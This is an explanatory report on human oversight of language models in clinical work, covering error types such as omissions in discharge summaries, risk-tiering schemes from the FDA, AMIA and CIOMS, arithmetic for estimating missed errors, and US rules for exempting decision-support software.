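# Human oversight, accountability and interpretability for language models in clinical decision-making

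## How language models enter clinical decisions and how their errors reach patients

A language model learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Hospitals and doctors' practices now use language models to summarise patients' records, write up visits, draft messages and suggest diagnoses and treatments. *Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang et al., 2025) describes clinical decision-making as a process of many steps, in which a clinician gathers data from different sources and keeps reassessing it to reach a diagnosis and a treatment. Text from a language model can enter at any of those steps, and it can change a patient's care without recommending anything. For example, a summary that leaves out a drug allergy can lead to a harmful prescription, just as bad advice can.

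### How a model produces text, and why fluent text can be false

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. In the main phase of training, engineers adjust the model to give high probability to the tokens that actually came next in the training text. They then tune it towards replies that people prefer. None of these steps checks a statement about a particular patient against the facts about that patient. The model can therefore write "The patient tolerated the procedure well" in the discharge summary of a patient who had no procedure, because that sentence is probable in a discharge summary.

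Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that next-word prediction pushes models towards plausible falsehoods and that the usual way of testing them maintains this pressure. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one in ten chance of guessing right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so developers who tune for the score end up with a model that guesses. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that when the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation, it gave three different wrong titles.

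Clinical products usually put the patient's notes into the prompt, which gives the model the right facts to draw on. The model can still leave out facts from the notes or add information that is not in them.

### The main clinical uses

Adoption has been fast. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI, the category of software that includes language models. The year before, the figure was 32%. Among individual doctors, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), from the American Medical Association, puts the share using AI for at least one task at 72%. (Its headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who are unsure which tools their practice offers.)

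Clinicians need summaries of long patient records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that clinical notes grew 60% longer in a decade and that clinicians spend more than five minutes reviewing a single chart. It evaluates a tool supplied by the record-system company Epic, in which a physician picks notes from a list and a language model summarises them using one fixed prompt. A discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay and goes with the patient to the next clinician. In the hospital survey, 34% used AI to generate discharge summaries and 33% used it to summarise charts for handovers between nurses.

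Drafting visit notes is the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes the tool, an "ambient scribe". With the patient's consent, it records the conversation and turns the recording into a formatted draft, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs. This takes more than transcription because, as *For the record* points out, a clinical note requires a judgement about what can safely be left out.

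A language model can draft replies to patient messages for a nurse or physician to edit and send (42% of hospitals use AI to generate messages for their patient portals), or it can label incoming messages by topic and urgency so that staff handle the pressing ones first. Safety teams can also use a model to assign a category and severity grade to incident reports, the free-text accounts that staff file after events such as a fall or a medication mix-up. Models can also extract adverse drug events by finding passages that describe apparent harm from a drug, such as a rash after the second dose of an antibiotic, and turning them into database entries for drug-safety staff to count. The hospital survey did not list incident reports or adverse drug events among its uses, so it gives no adoption figure for either. In sorting and extraction, the treating clinician may never see the output, and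 an error does harm by moving a message down the queue or keeping an event out of the count.

Diagnostic and treatment suggestions are a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's prevention, diagnosis or treatment. About 54% of hospitals use AI for this, though the figure includes older predictive software, and 17% of physicians in the AMA survey use AI to assist diagnosis. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a generalist had written to a specialist for advice to test 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

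Agents do more than draft text. They are language models connected to other software so that their output triggers actions. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Hyperscribe, which turns the audio of a visit into structured commands for the patient's chart, such as an entry for a medication or an allergy. Given permission, an agent can order a test or a drug in the same way. Other agents deal with patients directly, including their requests for medication. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that such agents met its standard for clinical safety between 56% and 99% of the time, depending on the model.

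### Kinds of error

A fabrication is a statement that the source material does not support; most of the literature calls it a hallucination. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited three commercial scribes and found that two of them produced notes of telephone consultations that included a physical examination. A fabrication can also be a real fact with one detail changed. In a comment that Kahl and colleagues reproduce, a physician noticed that a cardiologist had graded a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" and that the grade in the summary was "moderate". (The article's own discussion gives the change in the opposite direction.)

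An omission occurs when the output leaves out clinically important information that was in the source. Another physician in the same study found that the tool's summary didn't mention a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the original notes did.

AI scribes can attribute a fact to the wrong person. One clinician told Shah and colleagues that when a patient talked about her father's psychiatric problems, the draft note recorded them as her own. Reviewers of the same product found that it had recorded clinicians' personal anecdotes as patients' histories. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) found that 38% of the 141 British general practitioners it surveyed who used scribes reported seeing more errors when several patients or carers were present.

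An error in urgency means that a model ranks a case as more or less urgent than it is. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 41-year-old woman who tells a symptom checker that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the tool does not ask. It does not misread anything she reports, but it assigns her to routine follow-up.

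Some classifications, including the one in *Large language models in healthcare*, count omission and misattribution as types of hallucination. When designing a review process, it is better to treat these errors separately, because reviewers have to look for each one differently.

Omissions outnumber hallucinations in most counts. In Kahl and colleagues' study, physicians commented on 147 summaries and reported 46 instances of missing information and 5 hallucinations. The tool used a model from March 2023 with a context window of only 8,192 tokens, so some of the missing facts may never have reached it. Newer models show the same pattern, however. In a 2025 pilot at Stanford Health Care, an agent drafted discharge summaries for physicians. A table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* gives the published result as omissions in 25 of 100 summaries and hallucinations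 in 2. Only one summary had the potential for moderate harm, and Stanford (2026) describes the drafts as safe. Omissions also made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in treatment advice.

It is less certain how many omissions matter. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 drafts and compares them with 36 notes that six physicians had written about the same cases without the model. In 21 of those notes, the physician had left out the same item as the model. Any summary has to leave some things out, and an item that most doctors skip is probably not vital.

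### From a missing line to a stroke

The following case is fictional, but every step in it is routine. A 76-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets blood pool and clot in the heart. She takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, to prevent a clot from forming and travelling to her brain. She enters hospital with pneumonia, and on the fourth day the team needs to drain fluid from around her lung. They stop the anticoagulant beforehand to avoid bleeding. A junior doctor writes in the notes that the patient should restart it two days after the procedure.

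She recovers quickly and is ready to leave on the fifth day. A language model drafts the discharge summary from her notes. The draft covers the pneumonia, the antibiotics, the drainage and a follow-up X-ray. It omits the instruction to restart the anticoagulant, which was a single line among several hundred. The drug is also missing from the medication list, which shows only what she is taking that day.

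The discharging physician took over the ward that morning. He reads the draft, finds every sentence correct and signs it. A few days later, the woman's family doctor notices that the anticoagulant is no longer listed, assumes the hospital had a reason, perhaps a bleed, and updates her prescriptions to match the summary. Three weeks later, a clot leaves her heart, blocks an artery in her brain and causes a stroke.

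The error became harder to correct at each handover. While the summary was a draft, anyone who opened the notes could have added the missing anticoagulant. Once the physician signed it, it became the hospital's account of the stay, and by the time it reached the family doctor, the omission looked like a deliberate decision to stop the drug. Discharge reports are the main channel between hospital and outpatient care, and *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* notes that conventional ones are often incomplete, so doctors make this mistake without software too. The language model changes the physician's task from remembering to include the anticoagulant to noticing that it is missing from a draft.

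### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions are harder to check for than false statements, because a false statement gives the reviewer something to look up. If the draft mentions a splint, the reviewer can search the notes for a splint. To find an omission, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) write in *OmitEHR*, the reviewer must go through the chart, decide which facts matter, and then determine whether the summary covers them. The 5,000 hospital stays in their data contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay. A reviewer could therefore check a twenty-sentence summary for false statements with twenty look-ups, but would have to read, or already know, all 580 sentences to check it for omissions.

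In a test by Fox and colleagues, an automated checker detected added or altered statements more reliably than missing facts. They built 495 pairs of visit notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error, and had a language model score them under eight set-ups. When the error was an added or altered statement, the flawed copy scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the set-up (counting ties as half). When the error was a missing fact, the range was 50% to 63%, where chance would give 50%. They attribute the gap to omissions leaving the model no text to check.

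It is less clear that people also find omissions harder to detect than false statements. Kahl and colleagues state that they do, but Fox and colleagues cite an experiment on draft replies to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, and missed most of both. That result may not apply to discharge summaries, which condense hundreds of sentences, whereas a reply to a patient is short. Unaided readers may also see only some of what is missing. Physicians commenting freely in Kahl and colleagues' study reported fewer than one omission for every three summaries. When Lin and colleagues gave two clinicians a ranked list of possible omissions for each of 25 summaries, the clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary, counting any that at least one of them confirmed. The tools, tasks and thresholds for counting an omission all differed, so the size of the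 gap means little, but the higher count with a list is consistent with readers rarely noticing an omission until someone points it out.

### Who checks, who answers and what the checker can see

In case-by-case review, a qualified person checks each output before it affects care, as when a physician reads and signs a scribe's draft. In sampled review, a qualified person checks only a selection of outputs, often after clinicians have used them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month trial in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe and formally evaluated 356 of them (4.7%), grading each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. A sample like that can show how often a tool errs and which errors recur, but it does little to protect an individual patient. Random sampling at that rate has about a one in twenty chance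 of including a given faulty note, and the family doctor may already have acted on the note by the time a reviewer checks it.

Case-by-case review could in principle catch every error, but it depends on the reviewer's attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion or miss what it leaves out despite evidence against it, weakens that attention. Wu and colleagues point out that a more accurate model can make this worse, because a physician who has found the last fifty drafts correct has little reason to check the next one against the notes. Physicians do not always follow the model, however, and in the same team's randomised study of 101 physicians, those with AI assistance often left out the model's good suggestions.

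When a physician signs a summary, people tend to conflate three questions: who checks the output, who is responsible for the result, and what the checker can see. In the anticoagulant case, the discharging physician checked the output. Those who might be held responsible for the stroke include him, the developer (the company that makes the clinical product), the model supplier (the maker of the underlying general model) and the deployer (the hospital or practice that puts the product into use). Wu and colleagues observe that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, but whether physicians are legally responsible is for the courts to decide.

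The physician could see the finished draft and, if he looked, several hundred sentences of notes written mostly by other people. An interpretability method is any technique intended to show a person what a model's output is based on. One such method, linking each sentence of the draft to the note behind it, would have let him confirm the pneumonia, the antibiotics and the drainage in seconds. But the draft had no sentence about the anticoagulant to link, so to find that error he needed to see what the model had left out.

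## How much human review different uses need

Few hospitals could spare the staff to check every text a language model writes against the full notes, so regulators, clinicians and drug-safety experts have proposed matching the amount of review to the risk. They agree on the principle but rank some common tasks differently. A hospital also needs a separate calculation to estimate how many errors its reviewers will miss, because it can't work that out from a risk rating.

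### The FDA's two axes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper for comment, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper changes no rules but outlines a way to rate each product function on two axes.

Risk rises along two axes, activity and consequences. The activity axis covers what the function does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels: giving non-directive information, directing someone towards an action, taking an action under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The consequences axis covers how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

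*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, collects the FDA's examples. A score for a patient's cardiovascular risk is non-directive information, while a message to seek emergency care directs an action. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, since a mistake would probably mean a few more days of itching. Advice on whether chest pain warrants an emergency department visit, or on how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, ranks high, even though the software only supplies information in both cases. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke, because the drug can cause fatal bleeding.

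Developers can't move a product down the activity axis by softening its language. According to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an account by the law firm Hall Render, the FDA regards an output as more directive the more specific and personal it is, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may make no difference. The agency also asks how to rate conversations that drift from general information into instructions, and tools used by generalists or by patients, who often lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. For tools that decide how urgently someone needs care, the FDA is considering overestimates of urgency as well as underestimates, because sending too many people to hospital burdens staff and eventually makes users stop trusting the tool.

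Lenz compares the two axes to ISO 14971, a risk management standard for medical devices that considers the probability and severity of harm. In this comparison, the activity axis stands in for probability, because the more a system does by itself, the fewer chances a person has to stop an error. The match is imperfect. The discharge summary in the anticoagulant case recommended nothing, which puts it near the safe end of the activity axis, and a physician reviewed it, but relying on it still led to a stroke.

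Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not specify how much scrutiny each region of the grid would require, how the regions correspond to its three existing device classes, or which functions count as devices. The agency does ask about competency tests before sale and monitoring afterwards. Some documentation tools may fall outside its authority, as Hall Render notes, so visit notes may never be placed on the grid unless hospitals rate them themselves.

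### Other schemes, and where they disagree

*Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice* (Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues, 2026) offers hospitals a scheme that sorts uses into four tiers and that they can apply without waiting for a regulator.

| Tier | Examples | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Patient education, appointment scheduling, billing queries | Local procedures, approved prompts, human sign-off before content leaves the organisation |
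| Moderate | Record summaries, symptom checkers, draft follow-up notes and referrals | Clinician review and confirmation before output enters care, training on automation bias, audit logs |
| High | Treatment recommendations, discharge summaries, automated replies to patients about care plans | Clinical validation, approval by several disciplines, continuous monitoring, control of model updates |
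| Critical | Autonomous diagnosis or prescribing, mental health chatbots without clinician oversight | No routine use without extensive regulatory approval, safety trials, explicit consent, real-time human override and independent monitoring |

In this scheme, a clinician already has to confirm every output in the moderate tier, and the high tier mostly adds testing and monitoring of the product rather than more reading. The critical tier also includes some uses, such as training a model on real patients' data, where the concerns are largely privacy and consent, which checking outputs would not address.

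The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) argues in its *Proposed Policy Positions* that "clinician checks output" is not enough oversight, because a clinician has limited information during a single encounter and has trained in medicine, not computing. AMIA calls "human-in-the-loop" a widely endorsed but poorly defined idea and divides it into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to build the tool. In the clinical loop, a clinician accepts, changes or overrides an output. The governance loop covers which tools an organisation deploys and on what evidence. In the learning loop, someone monitors performance and takes responsibility when the model changes.

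AMIA also holds that riskier tools need more oversight, and that the degree of supervision determines how risky a tool is. A hospital applying both principles can reason in a circle, rating a tool as low-risk because a clinician checks its output and then concluding that the output needs little checking. It can avoid this by first rating the harm that errors would do without any review, then choosing a level of review to match, and finally estimating the risk that remains.

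Drug-safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, faces the same choice with far larger volumes of text. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) is a consensus report by regulators, companies and academics under the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). It bases the intensity of oversight on whether an error would have serious consequences for people and whether the system runs unchecked or together with a person. It distinguishes a human in the loop, who reaches the decision together with the machine, from a human on the loop, who checks a result the machine reached by itself. The working group tells organisations to plan for imperfect performance from both the human and the machine, and it does not treat the human as the standard of correctness.

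The sharpest disagreement is over autonomous prescribing. The FDA's grid separates antibiotics for strep throat from clot-dissolving drugs for stroke, so the agency could in principle ask for less evidence about the antibiotics. Mohammad and colleagues place all autonomous prescribing in the critical tier, whatever the drug, and AMIA wants the highest level of regulatory scrutiny for any fully autonomous system. The FDA's approach makes better use of limited attention if someone can predict the worst result of an error. That is difficult because even a routine penicillin prescription can kill a patient whose allergy the system overlooked.

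The schemes also disagree about summaries. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of tools for the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, classes case summarisation as a low-risk administrative task that needs only standard quality assurance. Mohammad and colleagues put record summaries in the moderate tier and discharge summaries in the high tier. Part of the difference may come from the setting. Several specialists discuss a summary at a tumour board, and one of them may know the patient, whereas a family doctor often reads a discharge summary alone. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, written for intensive care, states more generally that the same output may be appropriate in one setting and unacceptable in another. Its tiers also take account of whether clinicians can reverse a decision. A hospital would therefore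 do better to rate each use of a summary separately than to give all summarisation a single rating.

The FDA has the stronger position on symptom checkers. Mohammad and colleagues rate them as moderate and rely on a clinician to confirm the output, but a person using one at home has no clinician with them. The woman who was given a routine appointment for her sudden headache could not have known that the tool had left out the important question.

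All of these rankings rest on expert judgement. Mohammad and colleagues describe their article as a comment, and according to the intensive-care framework, no prospective trials in that setting exist to guide its tiers.

### Estimating how many dangerous errors get through

A rough estimate of what review achieves needs four numbers:

$$H = N \times e \times s \times (1 - c)$$

*H* is the expected number of dangerous errors, meaning errors that could cause harm, that reach patient care. *N* is the number of outputs, *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* is the share of errors that are dangerous, and *c* is the share of dangerous errors that the reviewer catches.

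Suppose a hospital's model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 (5%) are wrong, and 50 of those errors (10%) are dangerous. If reviewers catch 40% of the dangerous errors, 30 get through, compared with 5 if they catch 90%. To get the same improvement without better review, the developer would have to cut the model's error rate from 5% to about 0.8%. A 40% catch rate is plausible, since physicians missed most errors in the experiment on draft replies that Fox and colleagues cite.

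The same arithmetic supports having tiers of review. If a reviewer spends one minute on each output, checking all 10,000 takes about 167 hours. At a 90% catch rate, the reviewer stops 45 dangerous errors in that time. If the outputs were instead answers to billing queries, and only one error in a thousand could hurt anyone, the reviewer would be expected to stop less than half of one dangerous error in the same 167 hours, and the hospital could use the time better elsewhere.

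Reviewers tend to relax as a model improves, so a fall in the error rate *e* can also lower the catch rate *c*. If a new version halves the error rate to 2.5%, it makes 25 dangerous errors instead of 50. But if reviewers who used to catch 90% of them now catch 80%, 5 reach patients, the same number as before. If reviewers catch only 40%, 15 reach patients, three times as many as before, yet a hospital that measures only the model's accuracy would record an improvement.

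*H* also counts every dangerous error equally, whether the likely result is a rash or a stroke. A hospital can calculate *H* separately for each level of severity, which reintroduces the FDA's consequences axis. *H* can exceed the number of injured patients, because a pharmacist, a nurse or the patient may still notice the mistake.

Real values of *e* and *s* vary widely. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could answer questions from the records of 183 people who had undergone screening or treatment for breast cancer. The questions covered facts such as the type of tumour, whether it had spread, and whether the patient had received drug treatment before surgery. An automatic grader marked 95.3% of the 1,664 answers from the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, as correct and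 the other 78 as wrong. A medical oncologist reviewed those 78 and judged 15 to be correct, 15 to contain clinically insignificant errors and 48 to contain clinically significant ones.

About 3.8% of the answers were wrong. This was a lower rate than in the invented example, but three-quarters of the errors mattered. The Stanford pilot of discharge summaries showed the opposite pattern. The table applies the two illustrative catch rates to each case.

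| Case | Outputs with an error | Share of those errors that matter | Errors that matter, per 10,000 outputs | Missed if reviewers catch 40% | Missed if reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 10% | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Finnish record answers | 3.8% | 76% | 288 | 173 | 29 |
| Stanford discharge drafts | about 25% | about 4% | 100 | 60 | 10 |

The rows can't be used to rank the two tools, because "clinically significant" and "potential for moderate harm" are different thresholds and the Stanford figure depends on a single summary. The true Stanford rate could be well under 0.1% or as high as 5%. The comparison does show that overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review a use needs, since the summaries contained errors far more often than the answers did, but fewer errors that mattered.

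The Finnish figure of 2.9% clinically significant errors may be too low for ordinary use of Llama-3.1-70B. The oncologist who prepared the correct answers labelled the records twice, two months apart, without seeing the first set of labels the second time. The two sets disagreed on about one question in eight, and the researchers dropped those questions from the test. This made the answer key reliable, but it removed the cases where the records were hardest to interpret, and clinicians using the tool would ask about those too. However, the model dates from 2024, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

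The study also shows how much *e* can change within a single product. For the best models, accuracy on individual questions ranged from 87% to 100%. They were more accurate on facts that pathology reports state outright, such as which breast had the tumour, than on the order of treatments, which they had to piece together. A hospital could use such results to direct its reviewers to the questions the model answers less accurately. In 16 cases, the model answered one version of a question correctly but made a clinically significant error on a paraphrase. Compressing the model to use less memory could reduce accuracy far more. One form of compression lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1%, and another lowered it to 65.1%. An error rate therefore applies only to the set-up in which it was measured, and a hospital that changes the set-up needs to measure it again.

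### When staff read only what the model flags

The formula assumes that a reviewer looks at every output, which is often untrue when a model sorts text. Suppose a group of hospitals receives 100,000 incident reports a year and uses a language model to flag the serious ones. The model flags 2,000, and staff read these and confirm that 400 are serious, so four out of five flags were false alarms. Nobody reads the other 98,000 reports, so staff don't know how many serious incidents the model missed, and the catch rate *c* for those incidents is zero.

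In the terms that CIOMS uses, the same system runs in two modes at once, because a person checks the reports it flags but not the ones it leaves unflagged. Calling the whole arrangement human review would be misleading. The arrangement can also get worse over time without anyone noticing. Staff see every false alarm and have good reason to complain, so the hospital may adjust the model to flag fewer reports. This reduces false alarms but probably also increases missed incidents, which staff don't see.

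The remedy is to have a qualified person read a random sample of the unflagged reports. Mixing in some flagged reports and hiding the model's labels helps, because a reader who expects to find nothing is more likely to miss something.

If the sample contains no missed incidents, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the miss rate. Let *p* be the miss rate, meaning the true share of unflagged reports that are serious. The chance that *n* randomly chosen reports include no serious ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no misses in 3,000 reports, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no misses less than 5% of the time.

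The limit depends on the reader as well as the sample. It rises to about 0.125% if the reader recognises only 80% of serious reports, or to about 0.16% if the reader finds one miss in the sample.

The Finnish study has a similar gap. The oncologist reviewed only the 78 answers that the automatic grader had flagged, which left 1,586 unread. The grader compared the answers with the oncologist's own, so it probably missed few errors. Even so, if the oncologist had also read a random 300 of the unflagged answers and found no errors, the study could have concluded that probably no more than about 1% of the 1,586, or roughly 16 answers, were wrong.

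A miss rate below 0.1% can still mean that the model misses a large share of serious incidents, because the rate is a share of all unflagged reports and serious incidents are rare. In the example, 0.1% of 98,000 unflagged reports is 98 missed incidents, compared with 400 found. Even if a sample of 3,000 contains no missed incidents, the model could therefore still be missing one serious incident in five. To be confident that it finds at least 95% of them, the hospital would need a sample of about 14,000 reports with no missed incidents, which is seven times as many reports as its staff originally read.

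For rare events, CIOMS suggests enriching the test set so that it contains enough of them to measure performance. A safety team could, for example, gather serious incidents it learned about in other ways, such as from complaints or reviews of deaths, and count how many of the matching reports the model had flagged. With 60 such incidents and no misses, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% for the share of serious incidents the model misses. This takes far less reading than random sampling, but the incidents are not a random selection. Those that led to a complaint or a death may have produced longer and more alarming reports, which are easier for a model to flag, so a hospital would still need some random sampling to find serious incidents that staff described briefly and in mild terms.

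## What United States rules require of the clinician and the developer

Most federal rules on clinical AI in the United States apply to the software and its developer. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations, but the exemption doesn't require them to do so. Several states require human review by law, though they differ on what a reviewer has to do.

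### The four criteria for exemption

The FDA's power over a piece of software depends on whether it is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January 2026, explains how the agency applies the exemption. The developer must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

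1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
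4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses that pattern is a device. Language models that work only from written notes usually meet both criteria. A tool can qualify for the exemption if it summarises a radiologist's written findings, but not if it also analyses the scan.

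Software that advises patients or their carers fails the third criterion. The symptom checker that sent a woman with a sudden headache to routine follow-up would therefore be a device, although under separate policies the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk software for patients. The FDA is more lenient with summaries for professionals. Its examples of exempt functions include software that gathers medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a professional prepare discharge papers. A tool like the one that left out the anticoagulant could therefore be exempt from device regulation if it also met the fourth criterion.

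### What the FDA wants developers to disclose

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating, in the software or its labelling, what the product is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients. The software or labelling should also specify what medical information the product needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be. A plain-language description should cover the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the product is likely to work for their own patients. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing, corrupted or unexpected. These are recommendations, so a developer may satisfy the criterion in another way.

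Two FDA examples show how much detail the agency expects. One is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling identifies the intended users and patients. The tool still fails because clinicians can't tell what information it takes from the record or the radiologist's report, whether the developer tested it on separate data from a suitable mix of patients, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

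The other tool ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because it doesn't supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A similar tool for choosing chemotherapy passes because it does both and also shows the warnings from each drug's labelling. A clinician who doubts its ranking can read the studies and reach a different conclusion.

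### A single recommendation

Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options failed the third criterion. It still fails, but the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is called enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could start enforcing the requirements without a change to the statute.

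The examples include a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another assigns each person with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, such as referral to a spine surgeon. One argument for the change is that adding implausible options to a list gives a busy clinician more to read without making the decision safer.

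The condition is harder to apply to a language model than to a narrow tool, because whether only one option is appropriate depends on the patient, and a language model can give one confident answer for every patient. One of the FDA's examples is diagnostic software that lists several possibilities in most cases and gives a single diagnosis only when the alternatives are highly improbable. To do the same, a language model would have to distinguish the cases where other diagnoses are still plausible. If it wrongly gives a single diagnosis in one of those cases, the clinician may not think of the others.

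### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if it shows the basis for its alerts. The time frame alone can change a product's status. The FDA may exercise enforcement discretion for a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but not if the tool predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

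The guidance bases this rule partly on automation bias, which the FDA says gets worse in urgent situations because the clinician has less time to consider other information.

In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that clinicians making non-urgent decisions will have enough time and training to assess the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. That is optimistic, because a family doctor with a full waiting room may have less time for a routine recommendation than a specialist has for an urgent one. The FDA notes in its guidance that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it sets no minimum for the share of errors that clinicians should catch. Because the fourth criterion concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, a product can meet it even if most users never open the explanation.

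### Whether a language model can meet the fourth criterion

If "basis" means the process that produced the recommendation, no current language model qualifies for the exemption, because nobody can read a model's computation and say why it recommended one drug over another. Some uses do qualify if the word means grounds that a clinician can check without relying on the model.

Suppose a model recommends the lower dose of the anticoagulant apixaban for a patient with atrial fibrillation. It lists her age as 83 and her weight as 57 kilograms, and quotes the rule in the drug's labelling, which calls for the lower dose if at least two of three conditions hold: an age of 80 or over, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of at least 1.5 milligrams per decilitre. The physician can confirm her age and weight, look up the rule and reach the same answer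 without knowing how the model arrived at the dose. The model may, for example, have repeated the dose that appears most often in similar notes.

Much of the guidance supports this second reading. The FDA lists AI among the general methods a developer can summarise, and it expects a plain-language explanation however complex the software is. In its example of an exempt tool for kidney failure, the output shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline, much as in the apixaban case.

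Other parts are harder for a language model to satisfy. The mammogram tool failed partly because clinicians couldn't see which variables had most influenced its recommendations. A language model can list such variables on request, but the list is also generated text and may not describe the model's actual computation. A developer that builds on another company's general model may also know little about its training data. The FDA also says that a tool for drafting radiology reports remains a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that can't be traced to well-understood and accepted sources. A product that retrieves and quotes a named guideline is much more likely to meet this sourcing requirement than one that answers from its training alone.

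The exemption therefore best suits a language model whose recommendation follows from a published rule and a few facts in the record. It suits a ranking of antidepressants much less well, because the ranking may depend on evidence that only the model has weighed. Omissions are a problem in either case. The FDA wants software to flag missing input, such as a laboratory value that nobody entered. But in the anticoagulant case, the instruction was in the notes and the model left it out, so a check for missing input would have found nothing wrong.

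### The 31 source attributes

Until recently, a second set of federal rules covered some of the same topics. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which is in the same government department as the FDA, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes, and nearly all non-federal acute-care hospitals use certified software.

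ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023) gives January 1, 2025 as the start date for a new certification criterion on decision support. The criterion required developers of certified software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would maintain it. People often call this set of facts a model card and compare it to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), disclose publicly how they did so.

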